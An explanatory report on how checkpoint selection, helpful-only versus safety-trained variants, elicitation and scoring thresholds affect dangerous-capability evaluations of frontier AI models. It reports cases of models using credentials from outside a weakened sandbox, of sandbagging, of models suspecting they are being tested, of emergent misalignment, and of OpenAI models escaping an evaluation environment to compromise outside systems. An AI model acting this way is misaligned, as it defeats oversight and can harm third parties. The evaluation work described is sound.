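# How the choice of model versions and scoring rules affects measured AI risk

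## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the versions of a model they test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it while acting on its own. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, attacks on computer networks, and the automation of AI research. They use the results to help decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it.

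A training run produces many versions of a model, which differ in skill and in how readily they comply with requests. The developer has to decide which versions to test, how much effort to put into drawing out their capabilities, and what to do when their scores differ. These choices can change the conclusion about risk even without further training.

Whether a skill is dangerous depends on who might use it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment leaves a novice about as far from a bomb as before, because the novice still has no centrifuges. Good advice on growing a virus may be much more useful to a biologist who already has a laboratory. Many evaluations therefore try to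 measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes tests that vary greatly in the time and resources they need. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe enough, which takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for one particular skill, such as practical laboratory know-how, that experts believe keeps novices from building a weapon. The most demanding approach simulates a large part of an attack, often with human participants. Anthropic ran a test of roughly this sort, but only on paper, for its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with those models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two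 days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% on the graders' rubric, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, covers a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI has levels named High and Critical.

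A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

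### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos 5.1, described in Anthropic's *System Card* of September 1, 2026, is an example of how training produces different versions of a model. Its training began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The developer improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that its benchmark scores may mean little before further training.

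Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used human feedback, a written set of principles and the training of chosen character traits. Throughout the training run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, "snapshots".

Post-training can also produce two versions of a model: a safety-trained version that learns to refuse harmful requests, and a helpful-only version that the developer leaves without that training and keeps for internal testing. The two have different weights, so the helpful-only version is a related model, not the released model with its refusals removed. The name "helpful-only" is not always accurate. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5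 describes the equivalent version as having "reduced safety training".

An evaluator can go further and train a version to be good at something dangerous, to imitate what an attacker with the weights could make. This is called an adversarially fine-tuned version. The Frontier Model Forum lists such training as something developers could add to the low-refusal models they keep for assessment.

Near the end of the run, the developer settles on a release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to ship. Users interact with a configuration, which combines the model's weights with settings, tools and outside safeguards such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers). Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with classifiers that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity,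 and released Mythos to vetted users with some of those blocks relaxed. It kept this arrangement for the next pair (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A configuration can contain more than one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). An evaluator who gave Fable 5.2 a long list of biology questions would therefore get a score that mixed its abilities with those of Opus 5.

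### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when someone is trying to get it done, while propensity is what it tends to do. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 on a test of each. In the capability test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also placed it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This second test measures propensity, so the lower rate doesn't show that the newer model is worse at hacking.

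Testing what a model can do and testing what it tends to do require different versions. To learn whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running one autonomously. The fully trained model refused the task, which is evidence about its propensity but doesn't measure its skill. In an ordinary capability test, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so a safety-trained version can look less capable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even attackers with few resources can reach that hidden ability through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or basic fine-tuning.

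Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training. For the biology tests of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic supplied search tools and rewrote prompts after studying the model's failures. There is no fixed standard for how much elicitation is enough. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve and adding a margin, because users often find better techniques in the months after a release.

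A low capability score is thus ambiguous. The model may have lacked the skill, refused the task, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the evaluator may have used a poor prompt. Anthropic looked for refusal and sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. According to a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the transcripts came from four versions of the model: two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version. A single rate from such a sample would average over all four, although customers received only one. High scores are less ambiguous, but test answers that leaked into the training data can produce them.

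Propensity results can be less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### The weights and the deployed system

Most people use a model through a service, without access to its weights, and the developer can screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them because the developer has published them, avoids these safeguards and can also try to train the model to stop refusing requests. The risk of the weights comes from what such a person could do, while the risk of the deployed system is what remains with the safeguards in place.

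Anthropic tested the same Claude Opus 4 weights with and without new safeguards, using tens of thousands of requests, many of them plainly harmful. Without the safeguards, it counted 98.43% of responses to the harmful requests as harmless. With them, the figure rose to 98.76%, a difference about as large as the margins of error. The overall percentage barely reflects the safeguards' effect on the biology prompts, where they blocked every harmful response.

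Most of the protections that Anthropic lists for models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities apply to the deployed system. These are classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response to jailbreaks. Separate security controls protect the weights from theft. Evidence that classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests therefore does not justify weaker security around the weights. Nor does a high score from a helpful-only version show by itself that the public product is unsafe.

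Developers do not always distinguish between removing a model's classifiers and measuring its underlying capabilities. In one passage of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that the model "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities"; in another, it describes the same model as having more permissive safeguards than Fable. Mythos 5.1 is also safety-trained, and refusals lowered its scores on some biology tests enough that Anthropic took several of the published figures from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Removing the classifiers brings scores closer to the model's underlying capabilities, but safety training can still lower them.

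Some risks arise before a model is released to the public. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The July 2026 incident that CSIS describes gives a reason for these reviews. OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Safeguards around a public product could not have helped. A checkpoint that is never released can still pose a risk if staff run it with tools or if somebody steals it during training.

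### Ruling a model out and ruling it in

No test directly measures whether a model would help a real person build a real weapon, so developers set cutoff scores on tests that stand in for it. In a rule-out evaluation, they take a low score to show that a model is below a capability threshold. In a rule-in evaluation, they use a harder test and take a high score to show that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic set both cutoffs on its long virology tasks for Claude Opus 4, with the rule-out cutoff at 50% and the rule-in cutoff at 80%. A score between the two called for more testing. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations, and it describes rule-in evaluations as much harder to carry out because they typically need trials with human participants.

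The choice of version affects rule-out and rule-in conclusions differently. To rule a model out, the evaluator has to assume that the tested version was at least as capable, in the relevant respect, as the versions the conclusion covers. If the tested version was weaker, or refused half the questions, a low score is little evidence for ruling the model out. Testing a weak version is less of a problem for a rule-in conclusion, because a stronger version would presumably reach the threshold too. The main risk in that case is that the evaluator tests a version stronger than the released one and imposes safeguards that the released one did not need. Google at least states which versions its conclusion covers. Its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's thresholds "up to version 06-17".

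### The choices between a training run and a risk conclusion

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer treats a score below 50% on a virology test as ruling out a dangerous capability. The safety-trained release candidate scores 38%, partly because it refuses some tasks. A helpful-only version from a week earlier scores 47%, or 55% with search tools. If the evaluator gives that version five attempts at each task and counts any success, it scores 70%. With its classifiers on, the release candidate scores 3%. Three of these five scores, all from one training run, would rule out the capability, and two would not.

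Each of the following choices can move the result in this way while the underlying run stays the same.

- Which checkpoints to test. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4 in its bioweapons trial and acknowledged that it was probably less capable than the final one, though it did not expect the difference to change its decision.
- Which training variant to test: safety-trained, helpful-only or adversarially fine-tuned. The biology conclusions for Mythos 5.1 rest on a mixture. Anthropic generally gave its human testers an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, but it ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final version.
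- Which configuration to put around the weights. A model may have search tools or lack them, and it may answer at once or reason at length first. Classifiers may or may not stand in the way.
- How many attempts to allow. If a model solves a task on 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Evaluators write this quantity as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Whether 20% or 89% is the better figure depends on whether an attacker could try ten times and recognise the success.
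- How to combine the scores. In its machine-learning tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google found an average below the human baseline, yet in two cases the model's best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts, as it reports in *Gemini 2.5*. The same question comes up across versions, where an evaluator may report the release candidate alone, an average, or the highest score that any version reached (the maximum rule).
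- Where to draw the line. On one virology task Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, and Anthropic counted anything above 0.80 as notable. A line two points higher would have put that result on the other side, and so might a slightly weaker checkpoint. Little turned on it in this instance, because the model scored 0.87 on the companion task and Anthropic was already applying the safeguards for CB-1.

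## How scores differ between checkpoints of one training run

Scores on dangerous-capability tests rarely climb steadily during training. A score can jump between neighbouring checkpoints, fall after a training stage meant for something else, or drift a few points up and down with no clear pattern. When two checkpoints score differently, an evaluator has to work out how much of the gap is due to chance, because only a change in ability affects the risk.

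### Why two checkpoints score differently

The later checkpoint may have learned more, and some skills appear suddenly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked how Pythia, a public family of small language models, learned the basic skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A measure of the internal mechanism behind this skill rose from 0.019 after about 1.07 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one) to 0.93 at the next public checkpoint. A test of only the earlier checkpoint would have found the skill missing. Learning can also reverse. In the smallest model, the same measure had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

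Post-training often improves one behaviour at the expense of another. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate "teacher" model trained for safety, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. During RL, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Reflection then trained Beam to reproduce the outputs of this teacher and of another with strong general skills. In that step, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Testing the safety teacher just after RL would therefore have overstated how often Beam refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

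Scores can vary between checkpoints even when a model's underlying skill is stable. Each training step adjusts the weights using a small random sample of the data, so the weights fluctuate, and answers to questions near the edge of the model's ability flip between right and wrong. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in models with a billion weights. Over the last 30 checkpoints, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points. The paper also compared 20 such models trained with different starting weights or different orders of the training data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also tended to vary a lot across the final checkpoints of one run, so a developer can estimate a benchmark's noise from checkpoints it already has.

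*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the open model of the same name, applied this method to the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. It then dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ, because models usually switched between the more common answer and the less common one. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may not be able to drop a noisy test if it is the only one that covers a skill.

Measurement also adds noise. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same checkpoint can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, its total score will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs of the test. An evaluator can estimate this noise by repeating the test on a single checkpoint. Suppose the repeats have a standard deviation of 3 points, while single runs on neighbouring checkpoints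 have one of 5 points. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so changes in the weights account for a standard deviation of √(5² − 3²) = 4 points.

### Unstable weights and unstable measurements

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, tried to reduce both kinds of noise during pretraining. They trained models of 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints to make them steadier, and used the merged model only for testing while training continued from the latest ordinary checkpoint. They also scored each problem by pass@16, estimated from 16 answers, instead of by a single answer, to make the measurement steadier.

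They judged stability by whether scores rose in step with training, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of checkpoints and counts how often the later one scores higher. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs; if the later checkpoint wins 36 of them and loses 9, τ is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. A value of 1 means that the score rose every time, and a value near 0 means that it moved up and down at random. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found these values of τ:

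| Method | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, one answer | 0.863 | 0.788 | 0.378 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
| Five checkpoints merged, one answer | 0.910 | 0.874 | 0.310 | 0.839 | 0.733 |
| One checkpoint, pass@16 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.722 |
| Five checkpoints merged, pass@16 | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.631 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

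Using both methods gave the best average, though not the best result on every benchmark. In a separate comparison, merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks, from 0.237 to 0.745 on a reading test but only from 0.332 to 0.343 on GSM8K. These values are uncertain. For the smallest model on HumanEval, the combined method raised τ from 0.133 to 0.492, but the 95% confidence intervals (−0.31 to 0.57 and 0 to 0.89) overlap heavily.

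Allowing several answers helped only where the model had to write out a solution. On CMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Chinese, τ fell from 0.910 with one fixed answer to 0.304 with four attempts, because a model with four tries at a short list of options often guesses the right one. An evaluator who applied pass@k to a multiple-choice biology test would have the same problem.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether pretraining scores predict which model will do better after SFT. They pretrained 12 small models that differed only in how fast they learned during the last tenth of training, and gave them all identical SFT. With a single answer per problem, 33 of the 66 pairs of models reversed order after SFT, as expected by chance. With pass@16, 15 pairs (22.73%) reversed.

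Kendall's τ is higher when scores keep rising from one checkpoint to the next, so it counts a real decline as instability. The merged model also differs from each of the checkpoints combined in it, and Wang and colleagues report that it can outscore even the best of them. In risk evaluation, merging is useful for following a trend, but it doesn't replace testing the checkpoint that customers will get, unless the developer releases the merged weights.

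Their derivation is also relevant to how far apart checkpoints should be. If the noise in N checkpoints has an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the noise to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of its original value. With five checkpoints, the variance falls to 20% if the noise is uncorrelated, but only to 60% if the correlation is 0.5. Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart and argue that the noise was almost uncorrelated at that distance. The noise may be much more correlated between checkpoints from a short post-training stage, in which case testing five gives the evaluator little more information than testing two or three.

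### How far pretraining results carry over

The *MaP* experiments end at SFT, whereas many models that go through dangerous-capability evaluations have also had RL. During a long stretch of pretraining on similar data, evaluators can reasonably treat short-term ups and downs as noise around a trend. In RL, the developer is deliberately changing the model's behaviour, so averaging checkpoints from before and after the change could obscure what the evaluator is looking for.

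A high score before RL does not guarantee a high score after it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL from three SFT checkpoints, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the example answers. The checkpoint from pass 16 scored higher on single attempts than the one from pass 8, but its RL run collapsed. *From SFT to RL* (2026) found a milder version of this in detecting software vulnerabilities. RL from a checkpoint with five passes of SFT led to a score 9.1% lower than RL from one with three. According to the paper, too much SFT narrows the range of solutions a model tries during RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites earlier work with the same pattern and recommends judging a checkpoint by how well it could perform after further training, as well as by its present accuracy.

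Two checkpoints can also score similarly and then respond differently to the same training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained one copy of a pretraining checkpoint on 500 million more tokens of web text and another on the same amount of safety-related text. Both copies then went through the same SFT and the same preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. After preference training, the copy with the safety text had kept more of its refusals on three sets of harmful requests, even though it had not refused consistently more often after SFT.

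The training method also affects how much a stage changes a model. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared SFT with RL on tasks that a program can check, using four models and two subject areas. SFT shifted safety and controllability far more than RL did, although RL also improved accuracy on the tasks. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a brief round of SFT near the end of training has a negligible effect.

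### Safety behaviour from checkpoint to checkpoint

Papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model's safety behaviour can change during training while its task performance barely changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. Such training sometimes causes emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training. On average, 93% of task learning came before any misalignment appeared. In 5 of the 7 runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance and showed no misalignment. Two evaluators who tested checkpoints a few steps apart could therefore get similar coding scores but different safety scores.

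The reported score therefore depends on the rule for picking a checkpoint. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied the same phenomenon in OpenAI models, scored misalignment at every checkpoint in its RL experiments. It reported the last checkpoint before the share of incoherent answers exceeded a limit (5%, or 15% under a looser definition). One run collapsed and never earned a high reward, and the paper describes its choice of checkpoint for that run as arbitrary.

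*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared a starting model with two versions trained further, one only on the task and one to stay within its permissions. All three reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so a test that recorded only that would have given them the same score. With restricted permissions, however, the starting model finished without breaking the rules in 72.9% of 48 attempts, the task-trained version in 25.0% and the safety-trained version in 91.7%.

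Two checkpoints that behave the same can still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models with different histories the same safety training and then examined their internal states. Hazardous concepts generally remained more accessible in models with earlier exposure to harmful material, even when the models' refusals matched. The experiments covered three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older model family. They measured internal traces and do not show that such a model would give an attacker better help.

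Safety and ability can both get worse if training continues too long. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical environments, found that safety under one training method dipped at step 70 before peaking at step 90. The success rate under the study's main method had fallen to 0.31 by step 150. These figures come from 32 tasks and one training run per method, so a single task changes a score by about 3 percentage points, and small dips are weak evidence of a real decline.

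### Different checkpoints ahead in different domains

Anthropic has reported that dangerous capabilities develop unevenly across checkpoints of its models. In May 2025, it reported testing several safety-trained checkpoints of Claude Opus 4, several helpful-only ones and the release candidate, where possible both with and without extended reasoning. Some checkpoints did better on CBRN tests and others on tests of cyber skills or autonomy. Anthropic reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For that model, it ran the agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task, several times on each checkpoint.

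If the pattern is real, no single checkpoint is the most dangerous in every domain. A developer that chose its strongest checkpoint by coding scores might miss the one with the highest biology score.

But noise alone could produce the same pattern, and Anthropic describes it without giving scores for the separate checkpoints. If five equally capable checkpoints took three independent tests, one in each domain, and luck decided which came first on each, the chance that one checkpoint would lead on all three is 5 × (1/5)³, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, different checkpoints would lead in different domains. Some real differences are likely in Anthropic's case, because the group mixed safety-trained and helpful-only checkpoints and because post-training works on different skills at different times. Testing each checkpoint repeatedly would show how large those differences were.

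Most results in the Opus 4.6 system card come from the released model, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. Two scores in the card may therefore come from different checkpoints, so readers need to know which checkpoint produced each score.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for two checkpoints of one model on the same task. The task, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint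 finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed another simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had never completed it. In a press report, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities".

The comparison is fair only if both checkpoints were tested under the same conditions. Each had ten attempts at The Last Ones, and both posts give a limit of 100 million tokens. Neither post states whether the tools, prompts and surrounding agent software stayed the same, or what training separated the two checkpoints. Better tools in May could account for part of the improvement.

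Even under identical conditions, scores of 3 out of 10 for the older checkpoint and 6 out of 10 for the newer one are weak evidence that the newer one is better at this task. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often a gap at least this large would occur if both checkpoints had the same chance of success and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. Nine successes can fall among 20 attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways. In 62,120 of these, or 37%, the checkpoints' scores differ by at least three in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

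The older checkpoint succeeded in three of its ten attempts, so the newer one would have needed nine successes in ten to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

AISI's interpretation, that the newer checkpoint is stronger, is still plausible. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, where it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one never succeeded. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value is about 0.21, which is weak evidence alone but adds some support to the first result. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent as well. This measure can separate two checkpoints better than a count of complete attacks because it includes the failed attempts.

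Showing that a model can finish an attack takes much less evidence than showing that it cannot. Three successes in April were enough to show that the model could finish The Last Ones, and six in May did not change that conclusion. Failures are less conclusive, because a model with a 30% success rate still fails three attempts in a row 34% of the time. Even ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, at which such a streak happens one time in 20. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in May after the older one had failed in April, but the older one may also have had some chance of success. AISI cautioned in April that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation.

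An evaluator should therefore report the number of successes and attempts, the token limit, and what the simulation left out. In this simulation, the model started with access to the network, and no defenders tried to stop it.

The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the older Mythos Preview checkpoint and less often than the newer one. A ranking of the two companies' models would have depended on the month AISI received the weights it tested.

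### Where in training to test

Testing every checkpoint would be far too expensive, so evaluators have to choose. The end of each major training stage is a natural place to start, because new abilities and side effects are most likely to appear when the data or method changes. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), for example, followed a 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining and also tested checkpoints two-thirds of the way through stages. The third stage was the first to include examples resembling an agent's step-by-step work. A developer who tested only before the first stage and after the last could not have told whether that material or the longer texts introduced later had changed the scores. For post-training, the same approach means testing after SFT, after each long round of RL and after any final safety training.

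Spacing checkpoints equally within a stage is convenient but can miss fast changes. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied three models with about a billion parameters and found that a basic skill passed the paper's threshold within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Its ten checkpoints per model were closer together early in training, but it warns that some separate changes probably still appeared as one. At the other end of training, the misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* appeared within a run of only 40 steps. Checkpoint spacing should depend on how quickly behaviour is changing, and token counts and days are poor guides to that.

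One way to limit the compute spent on testing is to run small automated tests at the end of each stage and at one or two points inside long stages. If a score jumps or comes close to a cutoff, the evaluator goes back and tests the checkpoints in between. This only works if the developer has kept those checkpoints, so it helps to save them more often than anyone plans to test them.

It is worth testing a few neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training just to measure the noise in their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last five score 47%, 49%, 48%, 51% and 50% on a test with a rule-out cutoff of 50%. Their mean is 49% and their standard deviation is about 1.6 points. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which here is about 3%. If the release candidate were the checkpoint at 48%, it would pass by 2 points, but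 a little more training might have moved its score by more than that. Evaluators would need more attempts or a harder test before treating that result as a rule-out.

The release candidate always needs testing because no earlier checkpoint has exactly the same weights. Its tests should include the slow and expensive ones wherever time allows, and the results should name the exact checkpoint. If the developer then trains the model further, even briefly to adjust its tone, the new weights become the release candidate, and the developer needs to rerun at least the automated tests. AISI also noted, based on Mythos Preview, that later iterations of the same model can change estimates of what the most advanced systems can do, even without a new model release.

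## When a tested version can stand for the released one

The slowest tests often begin before training has ended. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, spent 15 days testing o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). It worked on earlier checkpoints than the ones OpenAI released. Repeating such work on the final weights could delay a release, so developers sometimes argue that the earlier result still holds. Their argument needs three premises:

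- The tested and released versions come from the same base model, meaning the model as it stood after pretraining.
- Training since the test has added no relevant capability.
- The evaluators brought out as much of the tested version's ability as users will be able to bring out of the released one.

OpenAI (2025) made a shorter version of this argument in its system card for o3-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. The released o3-mini had "small incremental post training improvements" over a near-final checkpoint with the same base model, so OpenAI concluded that results from that checkpoint "remain valid". OpenAI did not state the argument's premise about elicitation.

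### What a shared base model proves

Two versions built on the same base model are likely to have similar factual knowledge, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining. A shared base is weaker evidence that they are similar in anything post-training affects. In the permissions experiment described earlier, two versions of one starting model differed widely in how often they broke the rules.

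OpenAI made limited use of this argument for o3-mini. It carried over results from an earlier checkpoint only for red-teaming (attempts by people to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran everything else on the final model. But the red-teaming measured behaviour that a little post-training can change. In one exercise, people compared anonymous answers from several models and rated the near-final checkpoint about as safe as the older o1. In another, outsiders tried to jailbreak the checkpoint and had an average success rate of 3.6%, compared with 3.7% for o1-mini and 1.9% for o1.

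Some indirect evidence supported applying the jailbreak result to the final o3-mini. The near-final checkpoint had resisted jailbreak attempts by outsiders about as well as o1-mini did, and OpenAI found that the final o3-mini also matched o1-mini on automated jailbreak tests. Those tests would probably have revealed a large change between the two checkpoints.

### o1 and the last round of post-training

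OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. Its system card puzzled readers because o1 scored worse on several tests than the earlier preview version. Mowshowitz recounts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that this was because OpenAI had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on a near-final checkpoint. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that this checkpoint "does not follow instructions as well" and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

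Roon also defended the choice, writing that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. That purpose makes the problem worse, because a rule-out evaluation needs a tested version at least as capable as the released one, and Roon had just said that the released one was better.

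Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for testing a weaker checkpoint and for presenting the results as o1's. He sent OpenAI a draft of his article and asked which parts of the card described the released model. Two days later he had received no substantive answer.

Better instruction-following can raise a model's score on agentic tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model can fail these tests by calling a tool in the wrong format or ignoring a rule about how to submit its answer. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures in its own tests of o1 were probably spurious in this sense. In an invented example, a model solves 40% of tasks, and such slips cause 70% of its failures, which is 42% of all tasks. If further training removed half of the slips, and the model solved half of the tasks this opened up, its score would rise from 40% to about 50% although it had learned nothing about the subject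 of the test.

OpenAI has since described similar effects in its own results. On a test in which models try to reproduce code changes by OpenAI engineers, o3 scored 44%, and OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had done badly because it followed instructions poorly and had trouble with tool formats. OpenAI also cited better tool use and instruction-following as a reason o3 and o4-mini did better in simulated network attacks. The last round of post-training on o1 therefore improved skills that affect scores on OpenAI's own tests.

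OpenAI may still have reached the right conclusion about o1. It had rated the model's risk as medium for persuasion and CBRN weapons and low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and its rules at the time allowed the release of models rated medium. Mowshowitz thought that o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. In April 2025 OpenAI placed the stronger o3 below its High threshold in all three categories it then tracked, so o1 is unlikely to have been above it. The weak test therefore probably didn't change the decision to release o1, though it might have changed the decision for a model closer to the threshold.

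For o3, OpenAI tested intermediate checkpoints during training and then ran a final sweep of automated tests on the launch candidates, so it no longer had to assume that late training hadn't changed those scores. The published human red-teaming result, however, doesn't describe any one version, because the red-teamers saw several checkpoints and OpenAI pooled their ratings.

OpenAI then relied on the o3 results for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It stated that the o3 version of Operator "inherits" o3's ratings below High because it had received "minimal additional training". That argument is reasonable for the weights but weaker for the whole configuration, because browser access can raise scores by itself. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, browsing added 7% to the o3 launch candidate's score and nothing to o4-mini's. OpenAI had at least tested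 o3 with browsing before making this argument.

### The same weights with more computation

Sometimes the tested and released versions have identical weights. The premises about the base model and later training are then automatically true, and the argument depends only on elicitation.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking and a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, in which the same model uses parallel computation to follow several lines of reasoning at once and draws on them for one answer. OpenAI called its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun those tests on it.

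Whether this is justified depends on how the system combines its lines of reasoning, which the card does not explain. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and the system makes five independent attempts. If the system follows the majority, it refuses 99% of the time. If it picks the most detailed answer, it may comply whenever at least one attempt does, which happens 41% of the time. Similarly, a model that gets a question right 60% of the time would be right 68% of the time with a majority vote among five attempts, and 99% of the time if the system could always recognise a correct answer.

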